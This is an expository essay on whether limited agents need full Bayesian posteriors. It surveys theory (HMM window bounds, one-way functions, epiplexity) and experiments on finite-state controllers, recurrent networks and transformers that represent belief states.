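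A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards. With n hidden states, past and future observations share at most log₂ n bits of information, however slowly the hidden state changes. Predicting from the last (log₂ n)/ε observations therefore keeps the average error below ε. In one of Sharan and colleagues' examples, a process repeats a fixed binary sequence of length n. If the sequence is random and has length 1,000, the last 20 symbols are almost always enough for the agent to find its place in it. Only about 1,000 different windows of 20 symbols occur, so a table with a prediction for each one is small. An agent with this table predicts nearly as well as one that filters, without computing any probabilities for the hidden state.

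Even a short window can require a large table. With 16 hidden states and two possible observations, I is at most 4 bits, so a window of 20 guarantees an error of at most 0.2 bits. If every sequence of 20 observations can occur, the table has 2^20 rows, or about a million. To guarantee an error of at most 0.04 bits, the agent needs a window of 100 and a table with 2^100 rows. Many processes need much shorter windows than the bound suggests, but Sharan and colleagues prove that some hidden Markov models need windows of (log n)/ε, up to a constant factor.

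### What the average hides

Suppose a process produces 990 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and then starts over with new random bits. Sharan and colleagues use a process of this type to show that their bound is tight. An agent with a clock and ten bits of memory can predict the ten repeated bits perfectly. An agent that remembers only the last 989 bits can't predict any of them, because it forgets each original bit just before it has to predict the repeat.

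The second agent loses 10 bits in every 1,000 observations, an average error of only 0.01 bits per observation. If both agents predict the likelier next bit each time, the first is right 50.5% of the time and the second 50%. But if the ten bits are the combination of a safe, the first agent always opens it, while the second succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The second agent's window is 99 times the size of the memory needed, but it doesn't contain the combination.

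Sharan and colleagues accept that their theorem partly shows a weakness in average error as a measure of success. They suggest testing predictors only at selected steps, or giving more credit for rarer observations. In a POMDP, the reward function already weights the steps unequally. Their theorem also concerns an agent that only watches, and acting can lead an agent into the situations where its forecasts are poor.

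### When a better predictor exists but nobody can learn it

An agent that has to learn its table from experience needs enough data to fill it. If there are d possible observations, a table indexed by the last ℓ of them has up to d^ℓ rows. A hidden Markov model with n states has only about n² + nd parameters, or 288 in the 16-state example. With unlimited computation, a learner could fit those parameters with an amount of data roughly proportional to their number, and then predict by filtering.

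Sharan and colleagues show that limits on computation can remove this advantage. For some families of hidden Markov models, any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs about as much data as the table does, with an exponent of the same order, (log n)/ε. The proof assumes that it is hard to distinguish random sets of logical constraints from sets that have a hidden solution satisfying nearly all of them.

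Sharan and colleagues also give a version for binary observations. The process produces k random bits, followed by several check bits. Each check bit shows whether a subset of the k bits contains an odd number of 1s, except that noise occasionally flips it. The subsets are fixed but unknown to the learner. An agent that knew them could predict each check bit well by keeping a running odd-or-even count for it. To discover them, a learner has to solve a problem called learning parity with noise, for which the best algorithm they cite needs about 2^(k/log k) time and samples.

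The filter in this example takes little computation to run but a lot to find. A feasible learner may have to treat the check bits as coin tosses, even though a small posterior would be enough to predict them. The result depends on fragile processes, because corrupting even a few of the k bits makes the odd-or-even counts unreliable. Sharan and colleagues suggest that learners might do better on processes that remain predictable despite a few corrupted observations.

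### A secret that the evidence determines

Computation can also separate the posterior from the best feasible action when the agent knows the model perfectly. In a new version of the Tiger problem, a keeper tosses a coin to decide which door hides the tiger and draws a secret string x of 1,000 random bits. The keeper then pins up a note with two items on it:

- the string f(x), where f is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert;
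- the word "match" if the tiger's side agrees with h(x), and "no match" otherwise, where h(x) is a single bit calculated from x, with 0 for left and 1 for right.

The agent knows f and h. It reads the note and then either opens a door, with the usual payoffs of 10 and −100, or leaves and gets 0.

Only one string x produces the f(x) on the note, so the posterior gives that string probability 1. The string determines h(x), and h(x) and the second item together determine the tiger's side. The posterior therefore gives the tiger's true side probability 1, and the optimal policy earns 10 every time.

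A feasible agent can't find x. Cryptographers call f one-way if every polynomial-time algorithm's chance of inverting it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k, where k is the length of x. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that one can turn any such function into another with a bit h(x) that no feasible algorithm can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. Opening a door has positive expected reward only if the agent chooses correctly more than 10/11 of the time. The best feasible policy is therefore to leave after every note, as if the note carried no information about the tiger.

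If x had only 20 bits, a table of about a million rows would invert f at once, and a short program could try every string. With 1,000 bits, the table is too large and the search too slow. Precomputation doesn't help either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of one-way functions that lets the inverting algorithm store any advice in advance, provided its length is polynomial in k. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

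Suppose the keeper sometimes writes x on the note as well. Adding x doesn't change the posterior, but the best feasible agent opens the right door if it sees x and leaves if it doesn't. Claim 1 is then false, because the agent behaves differently after two histories with equal posteriors. The agent would earn less on average if it treated the two notes alike, so it isn't choosing arbitrarily between tied actions.

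Claim 2 can hold without helping the agent. If the keeper never reveals x, an agent that memorises the whole note has one memory state for each posterior, as claim 2 requires, but still can't tell where the tiger is.

Claim 3 runs into a deeper problem because a limited agent can have an accurate model of how its evidence arises and still be unable to hold the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from that model. Finzi and colleagues consider a feasible model that assigns probabilities in both directions, from x to f(x) and back. Suppose it correctly treats x as uniformly random and predicts f(x) from x with near certainty. By Bayes' theorem, it should then infer x from f(x) with near certainty, but that would amount to inverting f, which a feasible model cannot do. So for at least one string, the probabilities it assigns in the two directions must disagree, by a factor that eventually exceeds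 any fixed power of k.

Neural networks showed a similar gap. Rule 30 updates each cell in a row of black and white cells according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and many people believe it is hard to run backwards. Networks learned to predict the row after eight steps as well as theoretically possible, but when networks had to work out the starting row from the result, their error stayed above the theoretical minimum.

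In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid h of the 32 starting cells and had a network predict the row after four steps, one cell at a time. The computation the network needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with exact Bayesian filtering, which here means running all 2^h possible starting rows forward and discarding those whose results don't match the cells seen so far. Each additional hidden cell doubles the computation this requires.

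### "Minimal sufficient" for a limited observer

The usual definition of a minimal sufficient statistic ignores limits on computation. The definition in *AI in a vat* (2025), for instance, requires only that a function from every other sufficient statistic to the minimal one exist, not that anyone be able to compute it. In the keeper's game, x and f(x) determine each other, so by this definition they are recodings of the same statistic. But a feasible agent that also knows whether the note had "match" on it earns 10 if it has x and nothing if it has only f(x).

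One could require the function to be feasible too, but then the best summary for a limited agent may not be a coarser version of the best one for an unlimited agent. Suppose the agent can remember only one bit of information from the note, and the keeper reveals x half the time just before the agent acts. An unlimited agent should remember which side the tiger is on. A feasible agent can't work that out, so it should remember whether the note had "match" or "no match" on it. If the keeper then reveals x, the agent calculates h(x) and opens the correct door. Otherwise it leaves. Both memories are functions of the full posterior, which specifies x as well as the tiger's side, but neither bit determines the other.

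*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026), much like Mahajan's notes, requires a summary to be enough for planning. The summary need not preserve a posterior, but the definition doesn't limit the computation needed to extract predictions from it.

Nixon's test explicitly limits the observer, because it compares only the observations that a given family of controllers would face. A smaller family always gives the same grouping or a coarser one. But the test limits only the controllers' memory, not the computation needed to sort histories into groups. If the agent sees what is behind the door it opens, a controller that always opens the left door will face different observations after two notes that put the tiger on different sides. The test therefore separates those notes, although no feasible agent could sort new notes in the same way. Nixon's procedure for finding the groups takes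 time exponential in the number of steps, and whether a faster one exists is an open question.

Finzi and colleagues put the time limit into the measure of information itself. Among all programs P that can sample data and calculate its probability within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X using the program. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures the structure an observer with that much time can extract, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

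For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computation can describe the output in only 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. For a computationally limited observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length of 1,000 bits, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant. A limited observer that sees the output one bit at a time would therefore gain almost nothing from remembering earlier bits. The exact posterior over seeds, by contrast, would typically put nearly all its probability on one seed soon after the first 128 bits.

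With less computing time, there may be more structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of many steps of Rule 54, a cellular automaton whose patterns include shapes that move and collide. Networks that predicted the result directly extracted more structure as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because these networks had enough computation to apply the simple rule repeatedly, whereas the others had to learn many shortcuts. An agent with less time may therefore need concepts that an agent with more time can do without.

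Epiplexity measures how much structure a dataset offers, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. It doesn't group histories, so it doesn't show which ones an agent may merge. None of these definitions picks out a unique smallest summary that a limited agent can compute, update and act on.

### Where the posterior is the economical choice

The hard cases require an unusual function, a tangled network or an unknown model. When a compact model is available and the agent must decide repeatedly, a recursive posterior is often the most efficient good method known. With 16 hidden states and two possible observations, a filter stores 288 model parameters and 16 probabilities, and each update takes a few hundred multiplications. A table with one row for each sequence of 20 observations has about a million rows and may still be less accurate. Over 1,000 decisions, the recursive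 filter would perform 1,000 updates, while a program that stores the raw history and repeats every update before each decision would perform about 500,000.

The advantage is greater still if the hidden state never changes. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) considers an agent that sees the state but doesn't know which of k possible environments it is in. Its posterior is k numbers, one for each environment. Each update multiplies every number by the probability of the latest transition in that environment, then rescales them all. The paper's approximate planning algorithm calls itself on updated beliefs, and each call either has fewer possible environments left or needs fewer further visits to the state–action pairs that distinguish them. The paper also bounds the number of bits needed to store these beliefs. The bound is polynomial in most measures of the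 problem's size but exponential in one.

An agent that lacks the memory or computation for the exact posterior may still be able to use an approximation. After hearing the buzzer, the agent with 30 lamps could keep its 30 separate probabilities and ignore the links between lamps. It would lose some accuracy but would not have to store a billion numbers. It could also use the same 30 probabilities for many different decisions, whereas a table of actions might need new entries for each new task.

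These comparisons are only with other known methods, and another method may need less memory or computation for a particular task, as the counter does for the Tiger problem. To prove that no method needs less than the posterior, one would have to show that every smaller or faster program performs worse, and computer scientists can rarely prove lower bounds that general.

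## Experiments on what limited learners retain

Without a proof, researchers can still train agents with limited resources and examine what they remember. These experiments can show which of the possible memories training tends to produce, but not that an optimal agent must keep the posterior, because a different training method might produce a different memory.

Controllers with only a few memory states are the easiest to examine because researchers can see directly what each state does. A neural network's memory is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to look for the posterior indirectly.

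### Searching for a smell with a few memory states

A moth that follows a scent upwind smells it only now and then, because turbulence breaks the plume into wisps. *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers* (Verano, 2024) describes a model of this search that Verano developed with Emanuele Panizon and Antonio Celani. The agent moves on a grid of about 10,000 cells and at each step either detects the odour or doesn't. An algorithm adjusted the actions and memory updates of small controllers to make the expected search as short as possible. The researchers tested the resulting controllers on recordings of a real smoke plume.

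The table compares them with two other methods. Cast-and-surge is a hand-designed strategy that imitates moths and uses about 100 memory states to count the steps since the last detection. Infotaxis keeps the full posterior over the source's location and chooses the moves expected to give the most information about that location.

| Search method | Success, weak odour | Average steps, weak odour | Success, strong odour | Average steps, strong odour |
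|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 memory state | 72.3% | 2,190 | 82.2% | 1,982 |
| 2 memory states | 99.5% | 1,075 | 99.6% | 1,052 |
| 3 memory states | 100% | 495 | 100% | 390 |
| 4 memory states | 100% | 440 | 100% | 336 |
| Cast-and-surge | 100% | 350 | 100% | 273 |
| Infotaxis | 100% | 209 | 99.9% | 197 |

The averages leave out failed searches. An agent that knew where the source was would take about 94 steps.

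Adding a third memory state more than halves the search time, but a fourth saves only another 11% to 14%. When the researchers allowed a fifth state, it nearly duplicated one of the other four. Infotaxis is still about twice as fast as the four-state controller, partly because of its memory and partly because it knows its own position on the grid, which the controllers don't.

In the best three-state controller, any detection puts the agent in a state where it moves upwind. If it then smells nothing, it switches at a random moment to a state where it sweeps to one side, and later to one where it sweeps to the other, while drifting slowly downwind. Verano interprets the states as a coarse map, because the agent is usually in the upwind state when it is directly downwind of the source and in the sweeping states when it is off to the side. But an outside observer makes this map by counting how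 often the agent is in each state at each place, and the controller itself contains no probabilities.

The memory isn't a function of the posterior either, because the switches are random and the same history can lead to different states. A detection also resets the controller whatever happened before, so an agent that has just had its tenth detection is in the same state as one that has just had its first, although their posteriors differ.

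The result also depends on where the optimisation starts. Some runs ended with a different three-state controller that works more like a clock and performs about 30% worse. The walls around the search area probably also substitute for some memory. When the walls were removed and the odour was weak, the success rate fell from 100% to 75% for three-state controllers and to 89% for four-state ones.

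*Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* describes another way to search without a posterior. Its agents choose each move from features of the recent odour record. They have to start inside the plume or just outside it, whereas an agent with a posterior can start much farther away, because it can use each step without a smell to infer where the source is unlikely to be.

### Recurrent networks that learn from reward

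A recurrent neural network carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation. Like a finite-state controller, it cannot recover information about the past once its state has lost it.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network to predict the total discounted reward that would follow each action. In one task, a sign at the start of a long corridor shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. They then estimated how many bits of information each network's hidden state shared with the posterior over the environment's state.

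The information that the networks shared with the posterior rose during training, and networks that shared more generally earned more reward. For a corridor of length 50, the posterior contains about 6.67 bits, and the best networks shared about 6.5. No network that shared less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Yet the agent needs very little of this information to choose the right action. If it recognises the crossroads when it arrives, it needs only 1 bit, for the direction on the sign. Most of the rest concerns its position in the corridor, which it needs to predict the value of its actions. With the discount factor of 0.98, a treasure worth 4 is worth only about 1.46 from 50 steps away, so the correct prediction changes with every step. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, predicting the value of actions generally takes more information than choosing the best one. Training the networks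 to make these predictions therefore works like giving them an extra task, so the 5-bit threshold describes these networks rather than the memory the maze requires.

They also added hidden variables that wandered at random and had no effect on reward, much like the lamp in the Tiger problem, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the network's hidden state carried more and more information about the relevant variables and less and less about the irrelevant ones. In the corridor task, both trends continued long after the network had found the optimal policy.

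However, the networks didn't completely forget the irrelevant variables. With four of them in the corridor task, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, partly because there was much more to know. So the networks moved towards a coarser summary than the full posterior but didn't reach the smallest one.

### Two units or a hundred

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 2 to 100 units solely to predict future reward in a simulated mouse experiment. In the experiment, mice smelled an odour and, on 90% of trials, received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. Because no reward came on the other 10%, a mouse that was still waiting could not be sure whether to expect one. The model of this task has 25 hidden states, which record the kind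 of waiting period and the time elapsed.

Hennig and colleagues looked for the posterior with a linear decoder, which estimates each probability as a weighted sum of the network's activity. For networks with 50 units, the decoder explained 67% of the variation in the posterior, compared with 41% before training. Networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, but the decoder recovered the posterior much less well from them. The researchers conclude that predicting reward doesn't require a belief-like representation.

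This conclusion is about how a network stores the posterior and doesn't establish which histories the network merges. In this task, the posterior depends only on whether an odour or a reward came last and how long ago. It has 25 possible values: 14 after an odour, 10 after a reward, and one when the agent is certain that it is waiting for the next odour. A network that predicted reward perfectly would have to keep all 25 distinct, because any two lead to different predictions, either immediately or after a few more steps without an odour or reward. Two units can do this by representing the values as 25 points on a plane, but a linear decoder can't turn two coordinates into 25 separate probabilities.

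The textbook chapter *Memory systems* describes these networks as having a compressed version of the posterior that retains only the information needed to predict reward. In this case, that information is enough to determine the whole posterior. The compression reduces the number of dimensions without reducing the number of histories that the networks can tell apart.

The number of units is therefore a poor measure of memory capacity. Two 32-bit numbers have up to 2^64 combinations of values, far more than the 25 memory states the task requires.

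In a second task, the reward stayed small or large for blocks of five trials, and the networks had to infer the current block type. After each reward, their activity settled into one of two patterns, depending on the block. The patterns stayed distinct through pauses as long as those in training, but eventually merged during a much longer one. The posterior would have remained different for the two blocks indefinitely, but training had never penalised the networks for forgetting after that long.

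A different training objective can make the posterior easier to find. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes networks that have an extra module for making predictions and pass their memory through a narrow layer. In a task whose posterior has two dimensions, the researchers varied this layer's width from 1 to 32 units. Its activity differed greatly from that of a Bayes-optimal agent with one or two units, but matched it closely with more than two, even at 32. The researchers credit regularisation, a training penalty on needless complexity, with keeping the wide layers from storing other information, much as the penalty on memory does in Wentworth's theorem.

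### What a decoder can find

If a decoder can recover the posterior from a network's activity, the network must distinguish histories with different posteriors, at least among those tested. Claim 2 also requires the network to merge histories with equal posteriors, and successful decoding doesn't show that it does. A network that stored its entire history, like a lookup table, would pass the test, because a strong enough decoder could apply Bayes' rule to the stored history.

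Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this mistake the "readout fallacy". Earlier researchers had trained a network to combine two noisy cues about a stimulus, then frozen it and attached it to a larger network that received a third cue. The combined network used all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen network represented its uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network that only passed on its inputs would have done equally well.

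They therefore trained two kinds of decoder on each network, one to recover the posterior and one to recover the inputs. If the inputs are recoverable too, the network hasn't reduced them to the posterior. They applied the test to cue combination, to a task that required adding two hidden quantities, and to recurrent networks that tracked a moving quantity through 40 noisy measurements. None of the networks developed a minimal code for the posterior, and they mostly just re-encoded their inputs. Reducing the number of hidden units from 200 to 6 didn't change this.

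Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, which lets a network keep extra information as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior. The extra information could help an agent that doesn't yet know which details later tasks will need, but it means the memory distinguishes between histories that lead to the same posterior.

Decoding beliefs from a network proves little by itself, because it can also work on untrained networks. Hennig and colleagues found that a recurrent network with suitable random weights could support accurate reward predictions, and that a linear decoder could recover much of the posterior from it. In such a network, each odour or reward sets off a slowly fading pattern of activity that contains a trace of recent events.

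The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. Without a reward, the posterior returns to its resting value about 15 steps after an odour, and sooner after a reward. Every trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, while the best random networks took about 200 steps after either. This is better evidence that training had shaped the memory to the task, though it still doesn't show that the networks merge all histories with equal posteriors.

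### Transformers can reread the past

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each position, an operation called attention can draw on every earlier position within the context window, the stretch of text the network can use. The transformer therefore doesn't have to compress the past into a fixed-size hidden state, and in this respect it resembles the agent that stores every growl and recounts the list before each move.

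Forced loss of the past therefore can't explain why a transformer represents a posterior. The network may need the posterior to make the predictions it is trained on. Its limited depth may also be a reason, since later positions may benefit from reusing results that earlier positions have already computed. Another may be its limited width, meaning the number of values it can hold at each position. Or the posterior may be easy for training to find.

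In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of sequences from simple random processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible posteriors over them form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear decoder recovered this fractal from the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to, using its 64 numbers at the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the pattern disappeared, so the decoder hadn't imposed it.

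For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the posterior, so any network that predicts well must contain the posterior in some form just before its output. The researchers also used a process that produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. Many of its 36 possible posteriors give the same next-token forecast. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31).

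So this transformer kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. A recurrent network would need them later, but a transformer could recompute them from the earlier tokens. The decoder found these posteriors only when it used all the layers together, which also gave it more activations to draw on. A transformer can also predict well without representing the posteriors linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts the same process perfectly.

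*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how transformers arrive at such representations. It identifies a restricted form of belief updating that attention can carry out, and matches its geometry to that of the representations in trained networks.

### Posteriors in parts

In 2024, Shai and colleagues suggested that a transformer with the lowest possible error would need as many dimensions as the smallest model of its data has hidden states. Their own later experiments point the other way. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. A single summary covering all five together needs 242 dimensions, but five separate summaries need only 10 in total. (Two of the processes have a more general kind of hidden state, so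 their summaries aren't ordinary probabilities.)

The trained networks used about 10 dimensions. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results to those with 120, where limited width might explain the low number. The transformers learned the separate summaries even though they were wide enough to represent the joint one.

As with the 30 independent lamps, separate summaries lose no information here, so the saving comes from recoding the same information. In other experiments, the researchers linked the processes so that separate summaries did lose information. The networks still learned the separate summaries first, which is like ignoring the links between the lamps after the buzzer sounds. They added dimensions gradually as training continued. The networks had enough memory to keep the links, so they learned the coarser summary first because it was easier to learn.

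Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. If an observer sees all the outputs and the agents start out independent, the posterior still splits into one part per agent. After training, a linear decoder recovered each part with an R² of at least 0.992. R² was already at least 0.83 before training, so a high score alone would have been weak evidence that the agents learned this representation through training.

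They therefore tested whether the network used what the decoder had found. They replaced the activity that represented one agent's part of the posterior with the activity for a different sequence, and left the rest alone. The network's forecast moved about 98% of the way to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered posterior. Changing an unused copy of the history would not have moved the forecast. However, the test doesn't show that the network has discarded everything else, and it didn't work for every process they tried.

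In a further experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs from the network. This makes the parts of the posterior depend on each other, which raises the number of dimensions needed to represent it from 8 to about 22. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activity averaged 16 after training on the full data and 27 after training on the partial data, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The networks' activity thus followed the structure of the posterior, but not closely enough to predict its exact number of dimensions from the posterior's.

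All these transformers were small, and they learned from artificial processes whose posteriors the researchers could calculate. Nobody can calculate the posteriors for ordinary language, so a decoder has no correct answers to learn from. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding posteriors without such answers as the main step towards testing large language models.
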